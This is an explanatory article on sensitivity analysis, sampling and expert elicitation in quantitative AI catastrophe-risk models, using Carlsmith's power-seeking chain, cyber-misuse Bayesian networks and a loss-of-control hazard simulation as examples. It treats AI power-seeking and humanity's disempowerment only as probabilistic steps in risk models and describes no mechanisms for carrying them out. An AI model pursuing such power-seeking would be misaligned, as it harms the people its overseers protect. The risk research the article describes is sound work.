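# Input sensitivity analysis and reproducibility checks in quantitative models of AI catastrophe risk

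## What AI catastrophe-risk models compute and what sensitivity analysis asks of them

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe risk is an explicit calculation that turns uncertain quantities into a probability of harm or an expected size of harm. It is called a *risk model* here because "model" can also mean an AI system. Its inputs are the quantities it uses but does not compute, such as the probability that one step of a disaster happens, the number of attackers in a year, or the monthly chance of losing control of a system. Nobody has counted or measured most of these inputs, so the modeller estimates them using expert judgment. Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs and records how the result changes, usually to rank the inputs by influence. Reproducibility checks test whether the result and the ranking hold up with new random samples, a different panel of experts, or a rerun by someone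 who did not help build the risk model.

Interest in such calculations has grown with regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods and the field has not agreed on them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and severities to them. Published risk models differ mostly in how they arrange the steps.

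### Four forms of risk model

The simplest model is a chain of conditional probabilities. The modeller lists steps that must all happen, estimates the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these estimates. The standard example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It considers AI systems that are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what power over humans would do for those plans). Carlsmith calls these APS systems and estimates the probability that by 2070 they will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

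| Step, by 2070 | Estimate, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, at a cost above $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
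| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He did not update the six estimates in the text, so a reader cannot work out which ones had changed. A rise in step 3 from 40 to 80 percent would be enough on its own, and so would smaller rises in several steps.

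Fault trees and event trees come from engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both on a complex system. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate is used when several failures must occur together, and it multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate is used when either of two failures is enough, and it gives P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) if they are independent. An event tree works forward from an initiating event through a series of safeguards, each with one branch for success and another for failure. The probability of an outcome is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. Carlsmith's chain amounts to one path through such a tree, with every other branch counted as safe. In *A Methodology for Quantitative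 AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply this logic to AI by multiplying three terms: the frequency of a triggering event, the probability that the whole sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, without loops, in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends only on the quantities with arrows leading into it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built one for each of nine kinds of cyberattack. The root is an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of hacking tasks. Arrows lead from it to the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage done. The output is an expected annual loss in dollars.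 The network multiplies the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on the stage before it, and uses an OR node for a stage that any one of several techniques can complete. Because many of the quantities depend on the benchmark scores, the network partly captures how a capable system tends to help attackers at several stages at once. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a second network for the same domain, which merges expert opinions into a single distribution before they enter a node.

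A Bayesian network cannot directly represent feedback, such as AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors, because its arrows may not form a loop. A dynamic simulation can, because it computes the state of the world month by month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates a laboratory that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control, given that it has not happened yet. Capability raises the hazard, and accumulated safety knowledge lowers it. Each month spent with a model of a given capability adds hazard, and so does each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down therefore adds to the first kind of hazard and leaves the second unchanged.

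Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under a policy that puts safety research first and then repeats the normal development path later. The 8 percent assumes the lowest research productivity at which that policy still works as promised. Gan fitted the scenario to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75 percent is one of those judgments, while the 8 percent follows from the fitted equations.

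### Doubtful inputs, chance and doubtful structure

A probability such as Carlsmith's 40 percent for step 5 already expresses uncertainty about whether that step will happen if the first four do. He may also doubt that 40 percent is the right number, which is a separate uncertainty about the input. Suppose one analyst is sure that the probability of catastrophe is 4 percent, and another thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 8 percent. Both should accept the same bet on whether catastrophe happens, but only the second has something to gain from studying the inputs.

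A Monte Carlo simulation consists of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Each run fixes one value for every input, and the spread of results across runs reflects uncertainty about the inputs. Chance is the uncertainty that remains within a run after every input has a value. A chain like Carlsmith's accounts for chance by returning a probability instead of randomly drawing an outcome. A risk model that simulates individual attacks would return different losses from one run to the next even with its inputs held fixed, so an analyst would have to average out that variation before attributing differences in results to any input.

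*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a project that rebuilt Carlsmith's chain in modelling software. It distinguishes first-order uncertainty, about the outcome, from second-order uncertainty, about the probability itself. The project estimated second-order uncertainty from reviews of Carlsmith's report that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2022. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9.15 percent probability of catastrophe. In a distribution fitted to all the reviewers' answers, about a tenth of the estimates are above 17 percent and about a twentieth are above 27 percent. The reviewers were AI safety researchers, so the distribution doesn't include the views of sceptics outside the field.

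A few entries in the reviewers' table are blank because those reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. They doubted which steps and links the risk model should contain, and a wider range on any of the six probabilities would not express that structural doubt. Carlsmith partly agrees. Catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so he treats the product of the probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. Other critics object to the chain form itself. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, went further and declined to produce a number. He writes the risk as the probability that AI systems acquire six capabilities, including hacking and strategic planning, times the probability that they have dangerous goals. He quantifies the formula only partly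 because the theory behind it is too uncertain to establish that the listed characteristics are either necessary or sufficient.

### No record to score against

An insurer can compare a flood model with a century of flood records. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe because the events have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented. Waiting would not help much either. If one model puts the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, both make survival far more likely, so reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would barely favour one model over the other. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be useful.

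Parts of some risk models are based on data. Murray and colleagues took their baseline for cyberattacks without AI from case studies, agency statistics and threat reports, and an expert reviewed each scenario. In their methodology paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues observe that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Even in cybersecurity, though, damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the public registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an AI system was involved.

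Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop proposed internal checks as a substitute for comparing a model's results with outcomes. If the result barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least internally coherent. A wrong model can still pass both tests. For example, a chain of steps that omits the most likely route to disaster may give a stable ranking of the steps it includes. The checks help show how much input errors would matter and where the uncertainty is concentrated.

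### Three questions and a small example

A chain with three steps is enough to show how the methods work, and it has the advantage that most of the answers can be checked by hand. Let

P = p1 × p2 × p3,

where P is the probability of catastrophe and each input is the probability of one step given the steps before it. Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so each has a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The inputs are independent: learning one says nothing about the others. The numbers are invented and represent nobody's view of the risk.

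| Input | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Beta(0.6, 2.4) | 0.2 | 0.200 | 1 |
| p2 | Beta(0.8, 1.2) | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.5 |
| p3 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

The squared coefficient of variation is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is the useful measure of spread here because P is a product, so changing any input by a given percentage changes P by the same percentage. By that measure, p1 is the most uncertain of the three inputs, although p2 has a larger standard deviation. The mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means, so the mean of P is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04.

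One reason to run a sensitivity analysis is to decide which input is most worth learning about, which is called *factor prioritisation*. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), a study of software testing, gives the usual definition of the most important input as the one whose true value, once known, would remove the most variance from the output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to a forecast of runaway AI progress with six uncertain inputs, and computes the share of variance that knowing each one would remove. The definition assumes that every input can be learned and that all are equally easy to learn, which is rarely true for AI risk. We will learn the answer to step 1 of Carlsmith's chain by waiting, but step 6 is largely a question about what makes a future valuable, and it is hard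 to see what experiment would narrow it.

An analyst may instead use *factor fixing* to find which inputs can be set to a single value without meaningfully changing the output, in order to simplify the risk model or save the experts' time. For a single ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed 50 separate estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale. They reduced the number of questions by skipping any step whose probability without AI was already 85 percent or more. AI can raise the probability of such a step by a factor of at most 1.18, so the rule is sensible for estimating how much AI adds, though it is a rule of thumb and not the result of a sensitivity analysis. Whether a change is meaningful also depends on which output the analyst cares about. Fixing p3 at 0.5 in the small example leaves the mean of P at 0.04, but no run can then produce a probability above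 0.5, which removes some of the results that matter to someone worried about the worst cases.

The remaining question is which input values lead to the bad outcome (*factor mapping*). Suppose a regulator considers any P above 10 percent intolerable. If p1 is below 0.1, as in about 43 percent of the draws from its distribution, P cannot reach that level even if the other two steps are certain. Otherwise, the result depends on the combination of all three values. With p2 and p3 at their means, for example, p1 has to exceed 0.5. The answer is therefore a region of input values, which a ranked list cannot express.

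A ranked list can also fall short for the other two purposes. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the example of three inputs with scaled influence scores of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02. It would be worth collecting more data on the second, and the third could be held constant. If the three scores had been nearly equal, the list would still have ranked the inputs, but acting on that ranking would have been a mistake.

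### Moving one input at a time

The most common sensitivity analysis changes one input, holds the others at their central values and records how the result changes. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of practice in investment valuation, observes that most non-specialists take "sensitivity analysis" to mean only this. The method is appealing because any change in the result must come from the one input that was changed.

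In the small example, P is 0.04 when every input is at its mean. Raising p1 alone by one standard deviation gives 0.08, raising p2 alone gives 0.068, and raising p3 alone gives 0.06. These three increases add up to 0.088. Raising all three inputs together gives 0.205, an increase of 0.165, which is nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. The difference is due to interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. A table of one-at-a-time results does not show this dependence. Interaction also matters when inputs fall, since lowering p1 by one standard deviation takes it to zero, where changing p2 or p3 has no effect.

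Carlsmith's chain behaves in the same way. Setting any one of his six premises to 100 percent, with the rest at their published values, raises the product to at most 12.8 percent. But when he tried low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Reaching the upper figure requires raising several premises together. He also sampled the premises from distributions, which narrowed the range somewhat, but he warned that this missed some of the correlations between them.

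Varying one input at a time can also miss part of how inputs interact in Bayesian networks. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the example of a small medical network in which the probability of disease rises steeply when the probabilities of two positive tests increase together. Varying either probability alone shows only part of this pattern.

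*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube with the central estimate in the middle, this method reaches the centres of the faces but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the points it visits lie inside the ball that just touches the faces, which fills 52 percent of the cube. With ten inputs, the number of risk factors in the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues, the equivalent ball fills a quarter of one percent. This doesn't matter if the risk model is linear, because the effects of the inputs simply add. But a product of probabilities is not linear, and its highest values are all in one corner, which the method never reaches.

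## How uncertain inputs are given distributions and sampled

Sampling every input at once reaches combinations in which several inputs take extreme values together. To do this, the modeller has to specify how likely each possible value of an input is, not just a central value. Few experts can draw a probability curve on request, so the modeller builds one from three or four numbers that the expert gives for each question.

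### From an expert's answer to a distribution

Modellers typically interview experts to get a range and a best guess. In the methodology that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 at the research organisation SaferAI, an expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence of between 50 and 100 percent that the range contains the true value. The team uses this procedure to reduce overconfidence. The modeller then uses the stated confidence to convert the ends of the range into percentiles of the input distribution. If an expert is 90 percent confident and thinks the true value is as likely to be above the range as below it, the ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

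The team's own baseline estimates for a ransomware scenario have the same form. For the step of getting malicious code to run on a small company's machines, the team put the 5th percentile at 20 percent, the most likely value at 50 percent and the 95th percentile at 90 percent, and warned that the source material was weak. These figures refer to the average success rate over many attempts, not the outcome of a single attack.

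A beta distribution has only two parameters, a and b, so it can't usually match three numbers. Setting b to 2 keeps the arithmetic simple enough for a calculator. The probability that the input lies below x is then

F(x) = (a + 1)x^a − a x^(a+1).

| | Estimate | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(2.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 20% | 13.5% | 19.4% |
| Most likely value | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 95th percentile | 90% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
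| Mean | not stated | 50% | 55.6% |

Beta(2, 2) peaks at the best guess of 50 percent. But any beta distribution that peaks there is symmetric, and the estimated range is not, so the lower end comes out more than six points too low. Beta(2.5, 2) matches both ends to within about a point but moves the peak to 60 percent. Either fit is defensible, but the small difference in their means compounds when probabilities are multiplied. With ten independent steps and the same estimate for each, the expected product would be 2.9 times as high under Beta(2.5, 2) as under Beta(2, 2).

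Other families suit quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars. Suppose an expert is 90 percent confident that a successful attack causes between $100,000 and $10 million in damage, with a best guess of $1 million. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, fits these numbers with a median of $1 million and a standard deviation on the log scale of ln(100)/(2 × 1.645) = 1.40. Its mean is $1 million × e^(1.40²/2), or about $2.7 million. A triangular distribution treats the ends of the range as hard limits and joins them to the best guess with straight lines. Its mean is the average of the three numbers, $3.7 million. The PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched between the same two limits, with a mean of (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6, or $2.35 million.

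Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for everything else. They adjust the limits of the PERT distribution until the percentiles fit, rather than using the expert's range as the limits.

The choice of distribution family matters most for extreme losses. The lognormal in this example leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a figure above $75 million, while the other two, which are limited to the expert's range, rule out anything above $10 million. What the expert meant by "best guess" also matters, because the $1 million is the median of the lognormal, whose most likely value is only about $140,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where losses have a long tail, since their experts describe uncertainty about an average and not the full spread of attacks. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

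### Keeping an expert's answers together

When several experts each give a distribution for an input, there is more than one way to combine the distributions. For example, two experts might assess a chain of three steps, with the optimist certain that each step has a 10 percent probability and the pessimist certain that each has a 90 percent probability.

| How the modeller combines them | Probability of catastrophe in a run | Mean |
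|---|---|---|
| Average the two answers to each question, then multiply | always 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Pick an expert at random for each step | 0.1%, 0.9%, 8.1% or 72.9% | 12.5% |
| Pick one expert at random for the whole run | 0.1% or 72.9% | 36.5% |

Averaging the experts' answers hides their disagreement entirely. Picking an expert separately for each step restores some of it, but three quarters of the runs then mix optimistic and pessimistic answers into a view that neither expert holds. Picking one expert for each run keeps the distribution of each input the same but nearly triples the mean output, because the high answers now occur together.

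The same choice arises when the experts give ranges. The modeller can average the experts' probability curves for each input and sample from the averaged curve, which has two humps if two experts are far apart. Alternatively, the modeller can draw all the values in a run from one expert's curves. The better choice depends on why the experts disagree. If the pessimist expects AI systems to be much more capable in general, all three high answers follow from that belief and should stay together. If the disagreements concern unrelated facts, one expert may well be right about step 1 and wrong about step 2, so mixing is reasonable. Murray and colleagues draw one expert per run, with equal probability.

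### Drawing the values

To draw a value, a computer picks a number u between 0 and 1 and finds the x for which F(x) = u. With Beta(2.5, 2), u = 0.05 gives 19.4 percent. In plain random sampling, each u is drawn independently, so the draws may cluster by chance. Two other designs spread them more evenly. The table shows four runs of a two-input risk model under each design. Each pair gives the u for input 1, then the u for input 2.

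| Run | Plain random | Latin hypercube | Low-discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.94 | 0.125, 0.625 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.08, 0.66 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.625, 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.77, 0.31 | 0.625, 0.875 | 0.875, 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.64, 0.52 | 0.875, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.875 |

The plain random draws leave gaps. No value of input 1 falls between 0.25 and 0.5, and no value of input 2 falls below 0.25. Such gaps are normal, because four random draws land in four different quarters of the range only 9 percent of the time.

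*Latin hypercube sampling* divides the range of each input into as many equally likely bands as there are runs, takes one value from each band, and pairs the bands of different inputs at random. (The table uses the middle of each band, but software usually picks a random point inside it.) This covers the range of each input evenly, but may not cover combinations of inputs evenly. With two inputs and four runs, there are 24 ways to pair the bands, and a third of them leave two quarters of the square formed by the two ranges empty. One of these puts all four points on the diagonal, so that both inputs are always low together or high together.

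A *low-discrepancy sequence* is a fixed list of points chosen to cover combinations of inputs as well as each input on its own. The points in the last column come from a Sobol sequence, a standard type, and are shifted slightly to avoid zeros. Each quarter of the square contains exactly one of them.

If the output is the product of the two u values, its true mean is 0.25. The plain random draws give an estimate of 0.32, the Latin hypercube 0.25 and the low-discrepancy points 0.27. The Latin hypercube's exact match is luck, since the diagonal Latin hypercube would have given 0.33. With realistic numbers of runs, Latin hypercube sampling helps most when the output is close to a sum of separate effects, one per input. Low-discrepancy sequences work best when the output is smooth and only a few inputs matter. Both methods help less with events that happen only when several inputs are extreme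 at once, which are often the events of interest in catastrophe modelling.

### How many runs are enough

With plain random sampling, the error due to the limited number of runs is easy to calculate. If an event has probability p and the analyst estimates it by the share of N runs in which it occurs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a simulation of 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of never producing it. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 runs. Reducing the standard error of the estimated probability to a tenth of the true value takes about 100,000 runs, in which the event will occur about 100 times. Halving that error takes four times as many runs.

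Estimating the mean of a chain of probabilities takes far fewer runs, because each run returns a probability instead of simulating whether a catastrophe occurs. In the three-step example with beta-distributed inputs, the result has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.066, so the standard error of the mean after 1,000 runs is 0.066/√1,000, or 0.002. If each run instead drew a catastrophe or no catastrophe at random, the standard error would be 0.006, and matching the smaller error would take almost nine times as many runs. The larger numbers of runs are needed when the analyst simulates individual events or estimates how often the result exceeds a rarely reached threshold.

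These formulas assume independent draws, so for the other two designs an analyst can instead repeat the whole sample several times with fresh randomisation and compare the results. More runs reduce only the sampling error, not errors from a poor fit or a small panel of experts.

### SaferAI's method from scenario to loss

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. They kept a few that had happened before, were plausible, and gave AI an obvious way to help the attacker. They concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but argue that new kinds will be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

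They then split each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. Finer splits make each question easier to answer, but experts may picture different mechanisms for each step, so the combined estimates may not correspond to any coherent attack.

The next step is a baseline without AI. To test the review of these baselines, the team changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the justifications to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that some values might be false. He objected to all three altered values and correctly judged whether each was too high or too low. The test was fairly easy, since the changes moved the best guesses by 20, 35 and 65 percentage points and he knew to look for false values. Even so, he called the value that had moved by 35 points only "probably a little high". Because the test involved one reviewer and large errors, it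 gives some reassurance that review catches gross mistakes, but not much that it would catch errors of ten points.

The team uses benchmarks to model how AI affects each input. For each input, they pick a benchmark with relevant tasks, rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each selected task, they ask experts to imagine an AI system and to estimate the input for attackers who have it. The selected task is the hardest one the system solves reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The team then interpolates between the answers to get a curve from benchmark performance to the input. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, but they don't have to agree.

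One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried replacing the panel with a language model. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and averaged the results. Its estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks that measure similar skills, and its answers closely matched those of one of two human panels. These results are evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because the five simulated specialists share whatever mistakes the language model makes.

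The last stage fits the distributions and runs the simulation. Each run picks an expert, draws one value for every input from that expert's distributions and calculates the result without further randomness. The simulation multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. If several independent routes with probabilities P1, P2 and so on lead to the same outcome, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)….

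Murray and colleagues want the output to support claims of the form "there is an X percent probability of more than $Y in annual damage". The percentages in such claims describe how unsure the experts are about the average year. If everyone agreed that an attack succeeds once a decade and costs $100 million, every run would return an expected loss of $10 million a year. The simulation would show no spread, although real years would cost either nothing or $100 million. A regulator worried about a single very bad year would need a second layer of simulation to model chance, which the team lists as a possible extension.

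### Froolow's survey and the shape of the risk

Froolow (2022), a health economist, applied sampling to Carlsmith's chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a Future Fund contest. The inputs came from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that artificial general intelligence already existed, set no deadline of 2070, and separated a system out of control from one that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Froolow changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent, so a respondent who wrote 99.9 percent counted as more certain than one who wrote 100.

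Froolow ran the model 5,000 times, each time independently drawing one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplying the six answers. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same procedure in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible alien civilisations is unsurprising. A little over half of Froolow's runs gave a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The headline figure was 1.6 percent, whereas averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave 18.7 percent.

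Froolow explains that low and high answers do not cancel out when multiplied. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step cannot raise that even at 100 percent. A run therefore gives a high risk only when all six answers are high, because a single very low answer is enough to make the risk low.

Mixing answers from different respondents makes such runs more common. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10 percent, for a total of 19 such answers. If each run had used one respondent's complete set of answers, 24 percent of runs would have contained an answer that low. Drawing separately for each question raises that to at least 37 percent.

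The general pattern held in several checks. With only the self-described experts, or with the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers adjusted to match the Future Fund's 15 percent, between 35 and 40 percent of runs fell below 3 percent. When some steps were merged to leave four, the most extreme low results disappeared but the headline figure barely changed. When Froolow replaced the survey with Carlsmith's own estimates, varied by at most 1 percent, the result stayed close to Carlsmith's, as expected with almost no uncertainty to sample. The most important check, prompted by a reader's question about outliers, was to drop the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the headline figure from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

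The statement that the risk is "more probable than not" below 3 percent is also fragile. About 51 percent of the runs put the risk below 3 percent, and the standard error of that share is 0.7 percentage points. More runs would give a more precise share for these 42 people, but a different 42 could easily change it by much more than the standard error.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each run's probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds for all n runs, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same probabilities was 9.65 percent, and the median was a little under 3 percent.

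The mean, median and geometric mean of odds differ because most runs are low and a few are very high. The high runs pull up the mean. The median depends only on the middle runs, so it is the same whether the highest runs are at 40 or 90 percent. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, which makes it sensitive to how close the low runs are to zero. Suppose nine runs give 10 percent and one gives 1 in 100,000. The mean is 9 percent, the median is 10 percent and the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 4.2 percent. If the lowest run falls to 1 in 10 million, the mean and median barely change, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 2.7 percent. It is hard to believe that anyone's judgment about AI is good enough to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

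In reply to readers' questions, Froolow also calculated the simple mean of the answers to each question and the product of each respondent's six answers. These figures considerably change the interpretation of the published results.

| Calculation | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each question, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Draw each answer separately, then multiply | 9.65% | 1.6% |
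| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent occurs only in the right-hand column. Sampling changes almost nothing in the left-hand column, because the mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore left the expected risk almost unchanged but made the distribution lopsided, which lowered the headline number because of the average chosen. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the simple mean to 17.3 percent, close to the 23.2 percent that respondents gave, on average, when asked for the overall risk directly. Froolow accepted that mixing different respondents' answers might roughly halve the result, but did not consider this fatal when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

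Critics objected that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong number to act on. One gave the example of a bet that pays $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 percent of the time or one that does so 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, with a mean of 25 percent. At 25 percent the bet gains $5 on average, which is about what someone would earn per bet by taking it repeatedly with new coins each time. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a 9 percent chance of winning, so someone relying on it would wrongly turn the bet down.

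Another reader cited two large evaluations in which the geometric mean combined forecasts better than the simple mean or the median. Those evaluations used the considered forecasts of real people, whereas a run in Froolow's simulation combines answers from as many as six people and may be a forecast that none of them would make. For a decision with fixed stakes, such as how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, the simple mean is the right summary of the runs. The median is useful for the narrower question of whether the risk is more likely to be above or below some level.

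Froolow replied with only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and said that the essay's main point was the distribution. Suppose a buyer hears that a house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the chance is 50 percent for houses wired by one electrician and 1 percent for all others. The sensible response is to find out who wired the house, because it needs rewiring if that electrician did the work and hardly anything otherwise. This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. But until the buyer finds out, a fair price for insurance depends on the 10 percent.

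It is also unclear whether the survey measured that kind of uncertainty. A respondent who considers a step a coin toss would answer 50 percent, and so would one who thinks the step is either almost certain or almost impossible but has no idea which. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave them no way to record the difference, and some respondents complained that a single number could not express their view. The spread in the simulation therefore comes entirely from disagreement between respondents. If all 42 had held the second view about every step, they would have given identical answers, and the simulation would have shown no uncertainty.

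## Ranking inputs by correlation and regression

A Monte Carlo simulation produces a table with one row for each run, one column for each input and one for the result. An analyst can rank the inputs by measuring how closely each input column correlates with the result column. This takes no extra runs, and a spreadsheet can do it. But the usual measures detect only a straight line or a consistent rise or fall, so they can miss an input that strongly affects the result in some other way.

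### Correlation

The Pearson correlation coefficient between an input X and an output Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Cov(X, Y)/(sd(X) × sd(Y)).

The correlation between an input and the output is 1 or −1 if all the runs lie on a sloping straight line, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend. For the three-step chain P = p1 × p2 × p3, the correlations can be calculated without a simulation. Because the inputs are independent, each input's correlation with P is its coefficient of variation divided by P's coefficient of variation of 1.66. The correlations are 1/1.66, or 0.60, for p1, 0.43 for p2 and 0.30 for p3.

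Pearson's coefficient marks an input down if its effect is curved. Suppose an input takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in five runs, and the results are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 3 and 60 percent. The result rises every time the input does, yet r is only 0.73. The Spearman coefficient avoids this by replacing every value with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and then calculating the Pearson coefficient of the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

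1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a run's two ranks. In the example, every d is 0 and the coefficient is 1. If the two lowest results changed places, it would be 0.9.

Ranks also limit the influence of a few extreme results, which is why Saltelli and Sobolʹ (1995), in *About the use of rank transformation in sensitivity analysis of model output*, considered them useful for outputs with long tails. This is also a drawback for catastrophe models. If the highest of the five results were 6 percent instead of 60, the Spearman coefficient would still be 1, although that difference matters far more than any difference among the other four runs. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of how nanoparticles form, adds that ranks may understate the importance of inputs that act mainly in combination with others.

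### Fitting a straight line to the chain

Linear regression deals with all the inputs at once. It finds the weighted sum of the inputs that comes closest to the output, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. With a very large number of runs, the fit for the three-step chain is

P ≈ 0.04 + 0.20(p1 − 0.2) + 0.10(p2 − 0.4) + 0.08(p3 − 0.5).

The slopes are not directly comparable, because a change of 0.1 may be large for one input and small for another. Multiplying a slope by the standard deviation of its input and dividing by the standard deviation of the output gives the standardised regression coefficient. For p1 it is 0.20 × 0.200/0.066, or 0.60. The three coefficients equal the inputs' correlations with the output, as they do in large samples when the inputs are independent.

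With independent inputs, the square of each coefficient is the share of the output's variance that that input's straight-line effect explains. The squares are 36, 18 and 9 percent, and they add up to R², the share explained by the whole regression, which is about 0.64. The other 36 percent comes from interaction between the steps. The regression also predicts an impossible probability of −8 percent if all three inputs are 0, and 30 percent instead of 100 if all three steps are certain.

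The *partial correlation coefficient* measures the correlation between an input and the output after removing the linear effects of the other inputs. For p1, the analyst predicts P from p2 and p3, predicts p1 from p2 and p3, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The same procedure applied to ranks gives the partial rank correlation coefficient, which *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemic Models* (2025) uses to find which contacts between age groups matter most to the spread of a disease. The rank version assumes that the output consistently rises or consistently falls as each input increases, and it works best when the inputs have little correlation with each other.

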